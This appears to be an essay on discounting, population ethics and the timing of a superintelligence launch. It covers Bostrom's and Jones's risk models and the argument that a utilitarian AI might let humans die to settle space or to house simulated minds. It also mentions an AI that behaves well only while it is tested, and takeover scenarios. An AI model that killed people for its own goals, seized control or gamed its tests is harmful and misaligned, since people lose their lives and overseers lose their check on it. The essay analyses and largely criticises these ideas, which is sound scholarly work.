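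At a discount rate of 0.1 percent a year, the value of expansion would peak after 3,000 years. But Chichilnisky and colleagues assume that people can do little to change the risk of extinction, which comes from events such as asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and the slow brightening of the Sun. An AI that settles other stars escapes most of these, because no single impact or eruption can reach all its settlements. As the risk falls, so does the discount rate, and the distant future counts for more. The AI's own errors could still spread to every settlement. Gottlieb allows that misaligned superintelligence might threaten all settlements together, and if a single AI controls them all, this seems the most likely way to lose everything.

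### Does an endless future force a planner to discount?

The economists Tjalling Koopmans and Peter Diamond showed that, when the future never ends, no measure of value can treat all generations equally and also have two modest properties. The first is that it gives nearly equal values to futures that differ only slightly. The second is that it gives a future a higher value if one generation gains and none loses.

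Arrow (1995), in *Intergenerational Equity and the Rate of Discount in Long-Term Social Investment*, gives an example of what goes wrong when a planner does not discount future benefits. Only the first generation can invest, and each unit it gives up produces a small benefit every year for ever. Its loss is finite, but an endless series of people gain, so however much it has already given up, the planner would have it give up more, until it has almost nothing left.

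Chichilnisky and colleagues reply that the proof covers every possible infinite stream of welfare, and that a planner can treat generations equally when fewer futures are possible. They also point out that Koopmans started from the impatience of individual consumers. They report that Diamond himself does not think such results should decide how to weigh future generations.

Economists who want to avoid discounting can also compare running totals. Under the overtaking criterion, one plan is better than another if, from some date onwards, its running total of welfare is always at least as high. This ranks many pairs of plans whose infinite sums have no definite value, although there is still no best plan for dividing Gale's cake.

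The reachable universe contains a finite amount of matter, so an AI's future may well be finite, in which case the proof allows it to count everyone equally. But the AI cannot be sure that its future is finite. Bostrom concedes in a footnote that utilitarians may have to compromise on discounting if their actions could affect infinitely many people, and sets the possibility aside. Even if the AI takes that possibility seriously, the proof requires only some preference for earlier welfare. It does not support a discount rate of 1 percent over one of a billionth of a percent, and the choice between those rates determines whether distant galaxies matter.

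### Excessive sacrifice

Arrow's second argument does not depend on an endless future. He reports estimates that put η at 1.5 or less, so equal treatment would require people to save at least two thirds of their income. He considers this an unacceptable strain on them and concludes that the pure discount rate must be positive, which he very tentatively puts at about 1 percent.

With η at 1.5 and a return of 5 percent, a discount rate of 1 percent lowers the required saving only from 67 to 53 percent, which is still more than China saves. A planner can also lower the figure without discounting, by using a higher η. Chichilnisky and colleagues cite a more general result by Geir Asheim and Wolfgang Buchholz. Under certain assumptions about technology, any efficient plan in which consumption never falls is the best undiscounted plan under some measure of welfare. So even if present people should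 not have to save so much, it doesn't follow that later people count for less.

Discounting can also treat later people very badly. Suppose the AI depends on a fixed store of fuel, with η at 1 and a discount rate of 1 percent. Its best plan is to burn 1 percent of the remaining fuel each year, and after a thousand years people get less than 0.005 percent of what the first generation had. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Koopmans's approach was to test each ethical principle in several plausible economies before relying on it, because nobody can know in advance what a principle will require.

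Mogensen notes in *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?* that John Rawls also rejected pure time preference. Rawls instead limited sacrifice through his principle of just savings, which people would agree to if they did not know which generation they belonged to. Each generation should save enough to help establish and maintain just institutions, but once these are secure, it has no duty to make its successors ever richer. An AI that belongs to no generation is well placed to apply this principle. It would have a strong reason to leave present people a decent life and no duty of justice to maximize settlement, but Rawls does not say what it should do with a surplus as large as a galaxy.

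Arrow's objection changes when an AI does the saving. The AI would impose the sacrifice, which seems worse than a generation choosing to save two thirds of its own income. But saving two thirds of an enormous income may be no hardship. If the AI captured all the Sun's energy and saved 98 percent of it, people could still use some 40 million times as much energy as now falls on the Earth. The sacrifice would be severe only early on, while the AI still depended on the resources people need to live.

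### Partiality for nearer generations

People may also care more about some generations than others because of their relationships to them. Arrow thinks people have a duty to treat all generations alike but need not sacrifice themselves completely to it. Each generation might give full weight to its own welfare and the same lower weight to the welfare of every later generation. It would then decide how much to save while guessing what later generations would do with the money. Arrow argues that the outcome would resemble that of a constant discount rate, although no generation discounts that way.

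A controlling AI decides for every date, so there is no game between generations and no constant discount rate resulting from it. Only the lower weight on future people remains, and on the total view this does little to help present people. On Bostrom's biological estimate, a settled supercluster holds over ten trillion times as many people as the Earth does now. Even if each of them counts for a thousandth as much as a present person, together they count for over ten billion times as much as everyone alive today. Arrow's permission to favour oneself also suits a generation whose members have their own lives to lead, and an AI may have no interests that need such protection.

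Mogensen considers a version based on family ties, which he calls discounting for kinship. Parents may favour their children, and to a lesser degree their grandchildren, so people may give less weight to each successive generation of their descendants. This does not imply that remote descendants have a lower moral status. Similarly, Mogensen cares more about his wife than about anyone else, but he doesn't think other people matter less in themselves.

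One of Parfit's two objections to using kinship to justify a standard discount rate is that special relationships are irrelevant when people inflict grave harm. Mogensen doubts this, because diverting a runaway trolley from five people onto one seems much worse if the one is your own child. He adds that large projects change who is born, so on some accounts they do not harm future people at all.

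Parfit's other objection is that the discount rate would have to decline over time. This is a serious problem under cosmic expansion. Once kinship has faded to the relationship between strangers, it cannot fade much further, so the weight given to each later person levels off above zero. The settled volume keeps growing as the cube of time, so the combined weight of later people eventually exceeds that of present people, however low the weight per person.

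The AI has no children, so it could have reasons for partiality only through the people it acts for. Mogensen suggests that people alive today may, as a group, have reasons to favour those closest to them, much as a family does. An AI acting as a trustee for that group could favour its members and their near descendants. Newly designed minds around other stars, which descend from nobody, would count as strangers from the start. An AI that acts for all possible people could not appeal to these reasons.

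The AI also needs to know whether the group it favours changes over time. If it favours whoever is alive at the time, then in a hundred years it will favour a new set of people and have a reason to spend on them what it had planned to save for space settlement. Ramsey avoided such reversals by assuming a constant discount rate. Under a varying rate, people in 2000 would weigh 2000 against 2050 differently from people who made the plan long before. The AI can avoid reversals without any discount rate if it favours one fixed group, the people alive when it took control. It would then owe them a definite share, and their claims on its savings would end when the last of them died.

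## Risking the future to lengthen the lives of people alive now

A superintelligence able to end ageing might also kill everyone. Its developers can make it safer by waiting, but anyone who dies in the meantime never gets the treatment. In 2003, Bostrom applied his rule of putting safety before speed only to total utilitarians. For a person-affecting utilitarian, humanity surviving to settle space is not enough. People alive now must also live long enough to benefit, so she must weigh their risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe.

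He thought technological forecasts had too poor a record to justify putting the chance of such survival below about 1 percent. If welfare keeps rising with resources, even that chance could matter more to people alive now than the rest of their ordinary lives. He did not calculate how much risk they should accept for it, but he attempted to 23 years later in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*. The planner in his models could be a government, a company, or a controlling AI considering whether to switch on a far more capable successor.

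### Launching now or never

Bostrom's figure of 40 remaining years is roughly the gap between life expectancy at birth (73) and the median age (a little over 30). To get 1,400 years, he assumes that medicine designed by a superintelligence would hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That rate is about 0.07 percent a year, and someone who faced it forever would live about 1,400 years on average. He considers this estimate cautious, because a superintelligence could also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

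Suppose the only alternative is never to launch, and a launch kills everyone at once with probability *x*. Launching then lengthens the average life if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97 percent. For the general formula, let *m*₀ be the mortality hazard before a successful launch, meaning the chance that a person now alive dies within a year, and *m*₁ the hazard afterwards. A person who always faces hazard *m* lives 1/*m* years on average. If *q*₀ and *q*₁ measure how good a year of life is before and after, launching is better when

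*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁)/(*q*₁ × *m*₀).

If the superintelligence added only 20 years of life, the cut-off would be 33 percent, or 67 percent if it also made each year twice as good.

Bostrom has since stressed that he is not calling a 97 percent risk acceptable. The formula gives the risk below which a launch raises life expectancy, and it ignores the option of launching later at a lower risk. In the paper, he compares the choice to that of a patient who will die without heart surgery but may benefit from waiting for a better surgeon.

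### How long to wait

Now suppose safety research reduces the risk *p* at a constant rate *k*, so that *k* = 0.1 means removing about a tenth of the remaining risk each year. For an average person, one more year of waiting lowers the risk by *k* × *p*, which adds *k* × *p*/*m*₁ years of expected life. It also adds the year itself. Against this, the person has a chance *m*₀ of dying during the year and missing a launch that was worth (1 − *p*)/*m*₁ years. The gain and the loss are equal when

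*k* × *p*/*m*₁ + 1 = *m*₀ × (1 − *p*)/*m*₁, so *p* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *k*).

The planner should wait while the risk is above this threshold and launch once it has fallen that far. In his first appendix, Bostrom instead looks for the launch date *t* that gives people the most expected years of life. If the risk today is *p*₀, he finds

*t* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀ × (*m*₀ + *k*)/(*m*₀ − *m*₁)].

By that date the risk has fallen to *p*₀ × e^(−*kt*), which equals the threshold above. With hazards of 1 in 40 and 1 in 1,400 and *k* = 0.1, the planner should launch at a risk of about 19 percent. The table gives the threshold and the wait for other rates of progress.

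| *k* | Fall in risk over one year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% | Wait from 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | none | none | 31 years |
| 0.1 | 10% | 19% | 3 months | 9 years | 16 years |
| 0.5 | 39% | 4.6% | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
| 2 | 86% | 1.2% | 1.4 years | 1.9 years | 2.2 years |

When the starting risk is 50 percent, the longest wait in the table occurs at a moderate rate of safety progress. Fast research soon makes the system safe enough, while slow research reduces the risk too little to justify the deaths that occur during the wait.

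The acceptable risk also rises when research slows. A planner who would otherwise wait for the risk to fall to 19 percent should accept 54 percent if progress drops to 2 percent a year. The calculation is sound for people who will otherwise die anyway, but it means that slow research would lead the planner to launch something more likely than not to kill everyone.

### The death rate now and the death rate later

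Bostrom's model assumes a constant 1 in 40 (2.5 percent) chance of dying each year, which makes waiting look much more deadly than it is. His own figure of 170,000 deaths a day comes to 62 million a year, or about 0.75 percent of the world's population.

Both figures can be right because death rates rise with age. Most people have little chance of dying this year and a much greater chance several decades from now. The average death rate over a whole remaining life is the right figure for the 97 percent cut-off, which compares entire lives. The stopping rule compares launching now with launching slightly later, so only the current death rate matters. If that rate is 0.75 percent and *k* = 0.1, the planner should wait until the risk falls to about 6 percent.

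That would take almost 21 years from an initial risk of 50 percent, compared with about nine and a half at Bostrom's rate. The best wait for people alive today is somewhere in between, because their death rate will rise as they age. If the planner instead cares about whoever is alive at the time, births keep the group younger, so the threshold stays nearer 6 percent.

One critic of the paper suspected that such a planner would never launch, because every year it would calculate that waiting a few more years was best. This is wrong as long as safety improves, because each year brings the risk closer to the threshold. Bostrom describes a more plausible way that a launch could be put off forever, in which the people in charge are never very old or very sick, so each new group has its own reasons to wait. He thinks competition would usually prevent this, but finds it more worrying when a single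 dominant actor controls the timing.

### Discounting the later years of a life

A pure time discount rate of 3 percent removes most of the value of very long lives, so it lowers the cut-off for launching now or never from 97 to 44 percent. With this discount rate, a life at a constant hazard *m* is worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) years, which is about 18 without a launch and 33 after a successful one.

Discounting changes the timing much less. Bostrom's second appendix adds the discount rate to the denominator of the stopping rule, which lowers the threshold at *k* = 0.1 from 19 to 16 percent. A planner starting from a 50 percent risk would wait about two years longer.

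If life after the launch is also better, the discount rate can have the opposite effect. If each year would be twice as good, the threshold hardly changes without discounting, because 1,400 years were already worth far more than 40. With a 3 percent discount rate, the threshold rises to 26 percent, because impatient people's dislike of waiting for the better life outweighs their indifference to its later centuries.

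At the same discount rate and *k* = 0.1, the risk threshold for launching never exceeds 35 percent, even if life afterward could be infinitely good. As the possible life gets better, the planner cares more about reaching it at all, and waiting a little longer still improves the odds.

### Does the thousandth year count as much as the first?

So far a life of 1,400 years has counted as 35 times as good as one of 40 years. Bostrom notes that few people would toss a coin to decide whether their remaining life doubles or ends at once. He therefore also tries a model in which the value of a life is proportional to its length raised to the power of 0.74. This corresponds to a risk aversion of 0.26, a typical estimate from health economics.

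On this curve, 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40, and the cut-off for a now-or-never launch falls only from 97 to 93 percent. A person with this degree of risk aversion would refuse the coin toss but would accept a 40 percent chance of immediate death to double their remaining life, which seems reckless. The estimates presumably come from people thinking about lives of ordinary length, so they are weak evidence about how anyone would value a second millennium of life. Bostrom also tries a curve on which the value of a life approaches a ceiling, and his setting for it gives an undiscounted cut-off of about 85 percent. If 1,400 years were worth only twice as much as 40, the cut-off would be 50 percent.

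The "full cup" view, as he calls it, would make the best launch date considerably later. On this view, dying before about 70 is a misfortune, but living much beyond 70 adds little. A superintelligence would then benefit most people mainly by improving their remaining decades, while a failed launch would take those decades from the young.

Bostrom rejects this view. He suspects that it appeals to people because they associate old age with pain, loneliness and declining abilities, which the new medicine is supposed to cure. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, more than two thirds of whom would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health. The study shows that old people value their lives even in poor health, but the high cut-offs depend on the value of another year staying nearly the same for centuries, which the study doesn't show.

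### People with different amounts to lose

A launch date that is best on average may be bad for many people. If someone has a 6 percent chance of dying this year, the stopping rule with *k* = 0.1 gives a threshold of 37 percent. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country already has the death rate that Bostrom expects after a launch. Unless the launch also made life better, she would gain nothing from launching this year rather than next, so she should accept no extra risk to launch sooner. People with miserable lives have less to lose and may also want to hurry.

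Many moral theories give more weight to benefits that go to people who are worse off. Bostrom argues that this weighting would usually bring the launch forward, since the sick, the old and the poor tend to benefit from haste. He finds that the younger populations of poor countries narrow the gap in average remaining life between rich and poor countries but do not close it.

The argument depends partly on how length of life affects who is worse off. If it is those with fewer years left, the old get priority and the launch should come sooner, whereas the young get priority if it is those who have lived fewer years so far. Bostrom tests the second view with two people, aged 10 and 20, who will both die at 30. There is only one dose of a drug that would let its recipient live to 50, and he finds it implausible that the younger person has the stronger claim to it. He prefers to compare the total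 length of people's lives, which gives the two equal claims. In rich countries this measure also tends to favour the old, because medical progress will probably give today's children longer lives than people now in middle age.

### Pausing when the system already exists

Safety research may speed up once researchers have a superintelligence that is ready to deploy, because they can then examine it directly and use its abilities to help with the work. Until then, they can study only weaker systems. Bostrom expects a burst of progress lasting weeks or months, then a year or so of slower progress, and eventually very little.

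He concludes that developers should move quickly until such a system exists and then pause before deploying it widely, which he summarizes as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". In many of his scenarios, the best pause lasts between a few months and a few years. The pause is limited because the stopping rule's threshold rises as research progress slows. While research is removing 70 percent of the risk each year, the threshold is about 2 percent, so waiting is clearly worthwhile. Once progress slows to a few percent a year, the threshold is so high that the planner should usually launch.

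A pause also gives time for tests. Bostrom models a planner who thinks a new system's risk is equally likely to be 1, 5, 20, 50, 80, 95 or 99 percent, an average of 50. A system with risk *r* fails each test with probability *r*. Ignoring improvements made before the test, one pass lowers the average to about 20 percent and one failure raises it to about 80. The planner should therefore decide in advance how to respond to each result instead of fixing a launch date. This assumes that a dangerous system cannot recognize a test and behave well until the test ends.

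Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or into secret military projects, or hardware might keep improving during the pause and make the eventual launch more abrupt. An AI that controlled all resources would avoid most of these problems, though it could still pause for too long.

### The same rule on the total view

On the total view, a year of waiting does not lose the people who die during it in the same way, because others can live later. It loses the fraction of the cosmic settlement that slips away, which is less than a billionth. If *L* is the fraction of the future's value that each year of waiting destroys, the threshold becomes

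*p* = *L*/(*L* + *k*).

Even if *L* were a full billionth, the planner should wait until the risk was about one in a hundred million.

Waiting may also be dangerous, since a war or an engineered disease could destroy civilization before the launch. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) compares this background risk with the single large risk of switching on a superintelligence. If the background existential risk is 0.1 percent a year and a successful launch would end it, *L* is about 0.001, and the accepted risk at *k* = 0.1 rises to about 1 percent. Binder was surprised to find that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and noted that selfish actors should accept more.

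| What the planner loses by waiting | Loss per year | Launch when risk reaches | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people, at Bostrom's death rate | 2.5% | 19% | 9 years |
| Present people, at today's death rate | 0.75% | 6% | 21 years |
| The whole future, through background risk | 0.1% | 1% | 39 years |
| Galaxies and energy alone | a billionth | one in 100 million | 177 years |

The last row should not be taken literally, because researchers are unlikely to keep removing a tenth of the remaining risk every year for almost two centuries. The other rows differ by only a few decades, which is surprisingly little given that one theory covers eight billion people and another covers 10²³ or more. The gap is small because safety improves exponentially in the model.

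Those decades still matter a great deal to people alive now. At Bostrom's death rate, they can expect 899 more years of life if the launch comes after nine and a half years, but about 545 if it comes after 39. With the same background risk, humanity's chance of surviving the launch is about 80 percent on the earlier date and 95 percent on the later one.

A compromise does well by both standards. One critic recalculated Bostrom's model on the assumption that people would give up a tenth of their life expectancy for the sake of all future generations. In this example, they would launch after about 20 years at a 7 percent risk, and humanity would have a 91 percent chance of survival. Future generations would get about three quarters of the improvement that the longer wait offers.

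### When the prize is economic growth

Economists have studied a similar gamble in which AI makes people richer. In *The AI Dilemma*, Jones (2024) asks under what conditions society should continue or stop rapid AI progress. In his model, a utilitarian planner chooses how long to run an AI that speeds up growth but could cause extinction in any year. In a talk for the Princeton lecture series Markus' Academy (2023), Jones first assumed logarithmic utility, so that each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare.

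The planner should stop when a further year's growth adds less welfare than the year's risk takes away. If AI raises consumption by a fraction *g* each year and causes extinction with probability δ, this happens when

(welfare from a year of life)/(welfare from a proportional rise in consumption) = *g*/δ.

Suppose growth is 10 percent a year, the risk is 1 percent a year, and the ratio on the left starts at 6. The planner should run the AI until the ratio reaches 10. With logarithmic utility, the ratio rises by 0.1 a year, so this takes 40 years. People end up about 55 times richer, and the chance of extinction along the way is 33 percent.

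Logarithmic utility is the case η = 1 in the Ramsey rule. If η is 2 instead, the planner should stop after four and a half years, having accepted a total risk of about 4 percent. Bostrom likewise reports that the best running time in Jones's model is very sensitive to how quickly the value of consumption diminishes. If the yearly risk were 2 percent, *g*/δ would be 5, which is below the starting ratio, so the planner should never switch the AI on.

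People should accept a higher risk of extinction if the AI would also lengthen their lives. With η = 2 and the same starting ratio, unlimited wealth could raise the welfare in a year of life only from 6 units to 7, so people should accept at most a 14 percent chance of extinction to become infinitely rich at once. If the AI also doubled their remaining lives, the cut-off would be 57 percent under Bostrom's first formula. Extra years do not lose value as people get richer, and if anything they become slightly more valuable. Bostrom reports the same pattern in Jones's work, where lower mortality greatly increases the total risk worth taking.

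The best length for a pause can be hard to find even in simple models of this kind. *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (Houlden, 2024) extends Jones's model to include safety progress during a pause. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in the code behind his table of pauses, which had looked for the best answer only among similar ones. With the corrected code, a pause is worthwhile for some settings.

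### What people want besides long lives

The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom measures people's interests in years of good life and ignores most of what they want. Many people care about future generations, for example. Häggström thinks most ordinary people would not accept even a 1 percent chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 in order to live to 1,000. Telling them that they misunderstand their own interests would be a kind of paternalism he does not favour.

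Bostrom discusses people's love for their families, but only for relatives who are already alive. A grandmother may want a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and a grandchild may want an earlier one for the sake of her grandmother. He expects these wishes to roughly cancel out. But a wish for humanity to continue isn't offset by an opposing wish in this way.

It can be added to the formula. Suppose a person values humanity's survival as much as *H* more years of her own life, and humanity will survive if nobody launches. The cut-off for launching now or never becomes

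*x* < 1,360/(1,400 + *H*).

If humanity's survival matters to her as much as her own remaining 40 years, the cut-off falls only from 97 to 94 percent. She would reject a 1 percent risk only if humanity's survival mattered to her as much as 134,600 years of her own life. Few people care that much about posterity, so if Häggström is right about what they would say, the main reason is probably that they value a thousand years far less than 25 times as much as 40. If 1,400 years were worth only twice as much to her as 40, valuing humanity's survival as much as 40 years of her life would lower the cut-off to 33 percent, and valuing it as much as 400 years would lower it to 8 percent.

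Some critics point to outcomes worse than death, such as permanent servitude to an AI or to the people who control it. The same expression covers these if *H* now stands for how much worse than death failure is, measured in good years of life. If the difference were 1,400 good years, the cut-off would halve to 49 percent. In Bostrom's models, failure is no worse than death. He also notes that a misaligned superintelligence might leave some people alive, which would raise the probability of misalignment that people alive now should accept.

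### A risk to everyone, or death for most

In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of catastrophe could also stand for the expected fraction of people who die when the superintelligence is launched. One critic pointed out that a 97 percent chance that everyone dies would then count the same as a certainty that 97 percent of people die while the rest live for 1,400 years. Anyone who gives the future even slight weight should prefer the second plan to the gamble, because it leaves 240 million people who could have descendants. Yet almost everybody would call that plan monstrous.

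Bostrom replied that killing people may be morally different from letting technology progress, even if the expected consequences are the same. The lottery would also produce extreme inequality between those who died and those who lived. These are reasonable grounds for treating the cases differently, but a planner that considers only life expectancy can't use them. A controlling AI built on his formula alone would be indifferent between the two plans. If it also gave some weight to cosmic expansion, it would choose the lottery, which is certain to kill 97 percent of people.

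Requiring consent might stop the old and sick from imposing a risk on the young, and the young from imposing a delay on the old. Häggström argues that a launch should have the informed consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population, and he criticizes Bostrom for not mentioning consent. A majority vote would still let either group impose its choice on the other. Responding to a similar complaint, Bostrom said that a patient decides whether to have surgery, but that analysing the risks can inform the decision whoever makes it. He also said that the person-affecting stance is not his overall view, though it might be one part of a more plausible one.

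### Lengthening lives by safer means first

Several critics complained that Bostrom treats superintelligence as nearly the only way to escape death from old age. Medicine might stop ageing without it, or people might preserve their brains at death in the hope that later technology could revive them. Bostrom agreed that progress on either would be a good reason to launch later, but he pointed out that longevity research has been slow so far and that very few people have signed up for brain preservation.

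This possibility is central for a controlling AI because it may already be able to do much of the medical research. Suppose it reduces everyone's death rate to 1 in 1,400 before it considers switching on a more powerful successor. If the successor would not improve life further, the stopping rule gives a threshold of zero. If the successor would make each year twice as good, the threshold without discounting is about 0.35 percent at *k* = 0.1. People who expect to live for centuries have time to wait for a safe launch, and total utilitarians also want them to wait.

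Bostrom finds a smaller effect when he lets mortality fall this far before the launch. The best pauses become longer, but not dramatically, partly because most of the safety gains come early and partly because he discounts at 3 percent. At that rate, the threshold in the same example is about 12 percent. The people in it could wait safely, but they are impatient for the better life the successor would bring.

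### The price of an extra year or two

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called on the industry to slow development of the most capable systems. Häggström had earlier worried that Bostrom's paper would encourage Amodei to go faster, but the paper's stopping rule can also justify a delay of a year or two.

At current death rates, about 62 million people die during each year of delay, and if the launch would have succeeded, each of them loses some 1,400 years of life. If the risk from launching is now 20 percent, each further year of delay is worth this loss to people alive now if it lowers the risk by about half a percentage point. At Bostrom's higher death rate, it would have to lower the risk by nearly two points. On the total view, with a background existential risk of 0.1 percent a year, less than a tenth of a point is enough.

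So a slowdown of this length would need to reduce the risk only slightly to benefit present people. If researchers removed a tenth of the risk in the first year, the risk would fall by two percentage points, about four times the reduction needed to make up for the delay. Time that developers spend making systems more capable does not count toward this reduction, nor does a year in which a rival catches up. Bostrom would also prefer the delay to come after a system is ready to deploy, when he expects researchers to learn most from it.

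## Replacing existing people with beings who would fare better

A failed launch would kill people by accident, but an AI that did exactly what its makers wanted might also kill them on purpose. The superintelligence in the LessWrong essay could settle space a little sooner by taking the resources that keep people on Earth alive. On Bostrom's biological estimate, a delay of even a thousandth of a second prevents more lives than there are people today, so an AI that counted every possible life equally would take all of those resources immediately.

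In *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”*, Sotala (2018) objects that most discussion of dangerous AI assumes one story, in which the system becomes superintelligent, escapes from its creators and takes over the world. A footnote in the book chapter he is summarizing mentions the LessWrong essay's sacrifice scenario, in which nobody has to lose control of the AI.

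Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, describes several ways an AI with utilitarian values might kill everyone. It might use up the resources people need to survive, turn their bodies into fuel or building material, or remove them because they could interfere with its plans. He also thinks a careful, peaceful approach could well be best for a utilitarian, since an AI that went wrong might fail to settle the cosmos, or might fill it with suffering.

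Even if the AI needed nothing from Earth to launch its probes, it could find a more productive use for the planet. By Bostrom's figures for computing, the sunlight that reaches Earth could power about 5 × 10¹⁵ simulated people, or roughly 600,000 for each person alive.

### The argument in four premises

Baum and Owe ask whether someone who could replace humans with something superior in all morally relevant respects should do so, even though every human would die. They call this the Difficult Question. Evolution shaped humans to reproduce, so it would be surprising if they were the best possible use of matter, and Baum and Owe reject favouring a species merely because it is that species. But it seems unfair to expect people to bring about their own deaths and those of everyone they love. Baum and Owe ask the same question about all life on Earth, since someone with no special concern for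 humans might still not want to lose everything familiar.

For a controlling AI, the case for replacement needs four premises.

1. The AI can produce more welfare from the resources that present people live on than those people would lose by dying.
2. A new happy life makes the world better.
3. Gains and losses add up across people, so enough gains to some outweigh any loss to others.
4. The AI ought to bring about the best outcome, whatever it has to do to people on the way.

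It follows that the AI ought to take the resources and let present people die.

Premise 1 is a factual claim. It is false if simulated minds feel nothing and the AI has no other efficient way to produce welfare, because killing everyone would then gain nothing. It can still be true if sparing people would use only a tiny share of the AI's resources, because the total view compares amounts of welfare, not proportions. Premise 4 is consequentialism, which is a claim about what to do, not about which outcomes are better. Someone can therefore accept the total view and reject the conclusion by rejecting this premise.

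### Denying that new lives make the world better

People who hold a person-affecting view deny premise 2. On the average view, a new life improves the world only if it raises average welfare. On critical-level views, a new life's welfare has to exceed some fixed level, and only the excess counts in its favour.

The table compares these views using invented figures. Ten present people would each have a lifetime welfare of 100 if the AI spared them, and 30 if it cut their lives short to make room for a thousand settlers.

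| Plan | Total | Average | Critical level of 60 | Present people only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spare everyone, no settlers | 1,000 | 100 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Sacrifice, settlers at 50 | 50,300 | 49.8 | −10,300 | 300 |
| Sacrifice, settlers at 500 | 500,300 | 495 | 439,700 | 300 |

The average and critical-level views protect present people only from settlers with modest lives, and an AI that can design minds would presumably make settlers who fare far better. Hong (2024), in *Group prioritarianism*, points out that a critical level high enough to exclude even the happiest artificial minds would imply that every human life makes the world worse, so its supporters should favour extinction.

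The critical-level and average views both have other problems. With a critical level of 60, creating a hundred people at level 50 lowers the total by 1,000, while creating ten tormented people at −30 lowers it by only 900, so an AI following this view should prefer to create the tormented people. Hong cites Parfit's objection that, on the average view, having happy children now would make the world worse if the ancient Egyptians were happier than anyone since.

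The total view avoids these results but implies what philosophers call the repugnant conclusion, that a large enough population of lives barely worth living is better than a smaller population of excellent ones. Ten billion people at level 100 have a total welfare of one trillion, and two trillion people at level 1 have twice that. An AI on the total view would create lives at level 1 instead of lives at level 100 if each took less than a hundredth as much energy.

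Person-affecting views protect present people, whatever the settlers are like. Their best-known difficulty is the non-identity problem. In Hong's example, exploiting the environment raises present people's welfare from 100 to 110 and leaves the next generation at 50. Conserving it leads to a different next generation, whose welfare is 100. Nobody is worse off under exploitation, because the people at 50 would not otherwise exist. Conserving seems clearly right, but a strict person-affecting view gives the AI no reason to do it.

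Hong distinguishes this strict version from a weaker one, in which harm to particular people is only one of several things that make outcomes worse. Under the weaker version, conservation can be the right choice, but so can the sacrifice if the settlers' welfare outweighs the harm.

Suppose a world in which a happy AI called Super Siri exists instead of some human is exactly as good as a world in which the human exists. If Super Siri is then made happier, the first world should be better than the second, although it is better for nobody in the second. Hong concludes that a strict person-affecting theorist must call the two worlds incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good. The strict view therefore offers no objection to replacing humans who have not been born yet.

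This view is also indifferent to extinction, apart from its effect on people already alive. Mogensen notes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that many people think the deaths of billions are only part of what would make extinction so terrible. Adding the procreation asymmetry makes the problem worse, because even a few miserable settlers would then give the AI a reason to keep space empty. Brauner and Grosse-Holz similarly note in *The expected value of extinction risk reduction is positive* that, on views that give priority to reducing suffering, settling space may look undesirable even if happiness outweighs suffering by much more than it does today, because total suffering would still increase.

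The philosopher Ingmar Persson argues that never existing is worse for merely possible people than existing with a good life. If he is right, every settler the AI fails to create is worse off for it, and a person-affecting view could support sacrificing existing people to create them. Bykvist and Campbell (2020), in *Persson's merely possible persons*, reply that his argument as he states it has false premises and is invalid.

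### Rights, and refusing to add up

A defender of rights denies premise 4, so she can accept that the sacrifice would lead to a better world and still forbid it. Knutsson mentions two standard cases against utilitarianism. In one, a doctor can save five patients by killing another and giving them her organs. In the other, a sheriff can prevent riots by framing and executing an innocent person. Most people think both killings are wrong. If a doctor may not kill one patient to save five existing people, it is hard to see why an AI may kill people to make room for new ones.

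A right not to be killed may be too weak when one AI controls everything. The AI could stop producing food, let people starve, and say that it had killed nobody. Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* calls the moral distinction between doing and allowing highly suspect, and in this case it does look like an excuse. A designer who relied on rights would still do better to include a right to the resources people need to live.

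She would also have to decide whether the right has exceptions. An absolute right would forbid the AI to kill one person even to save a billion. Suppose instead that the AI may kill when it saves at least a million lives for each life it takes. If new lives count as lives saved, it can easily meet that condition by settling space slightly sooner, and any other limit set with human emergencies in mind would fail in the same way. She would therefore also need to deny premise 2, so that the right could have exceptions only to protect people who already exist or will exist anyway.

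Others deny premise 3 and refuse to add up separate people's gains. Many would say that no number of people each gaining a minute of mild pleasure could justify one person's death. Refusing to add gains doesn't help much against the replacement argument, because each settler would receive a whole life, which may be longer and happier than the one a present person loses. To block the sacrifice, the objector also has to say that merely possible people have no claim to be created, which comes close to denying premise 2. Refusing to add gains does help if the settlers will exist anyway and the sacrifice would only make each of their lives slightly better.

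Refusing to add different people's gains or losses together has a serious drawback if the refusal applies to gains and losses of every size. An AI that never added people's losses together would have no more reason to save a million people from drowning than to save one. It could avoid this by adding only losses of similar size, but then it would have to add whole lives together, which is the step the replacement argument depends on.

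Hong also mentions work by Jacob Nebel, G. A. Cohen and Samuel Scheffler on reasons to keep valuable things from being replaced, even by more valuable ones. A view based on these reasons would protect existing people without treating every possible person as a claimant. It would presumably have to allow some replacement, since otherwise a planner could never improve anything.

### Treating humanity as a group

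Hong himself keeps premise 4 and counts only welfare. He considers super-beneficiaries, beings that turn resources into their own welfare far more efficiently than humans do. The resources that support one happy human would support ten of them, each with a hundred times that person's welfare. If replacing one human in this way makes the world better, so does replacing the next, and the best world has no humans in it. The total and average views both imply this. So does prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for worse-off individuals, because it still counts each new happy life as a gain.

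His alternative, group prioritarianism, gives extra weight to benefits for worse-off groups. He adds up the welfare within each group and applies a function *g* that rises more and more slowly, so that

value = *g*(welfare of humans) + *g*(welfare of super-beneficiaries).

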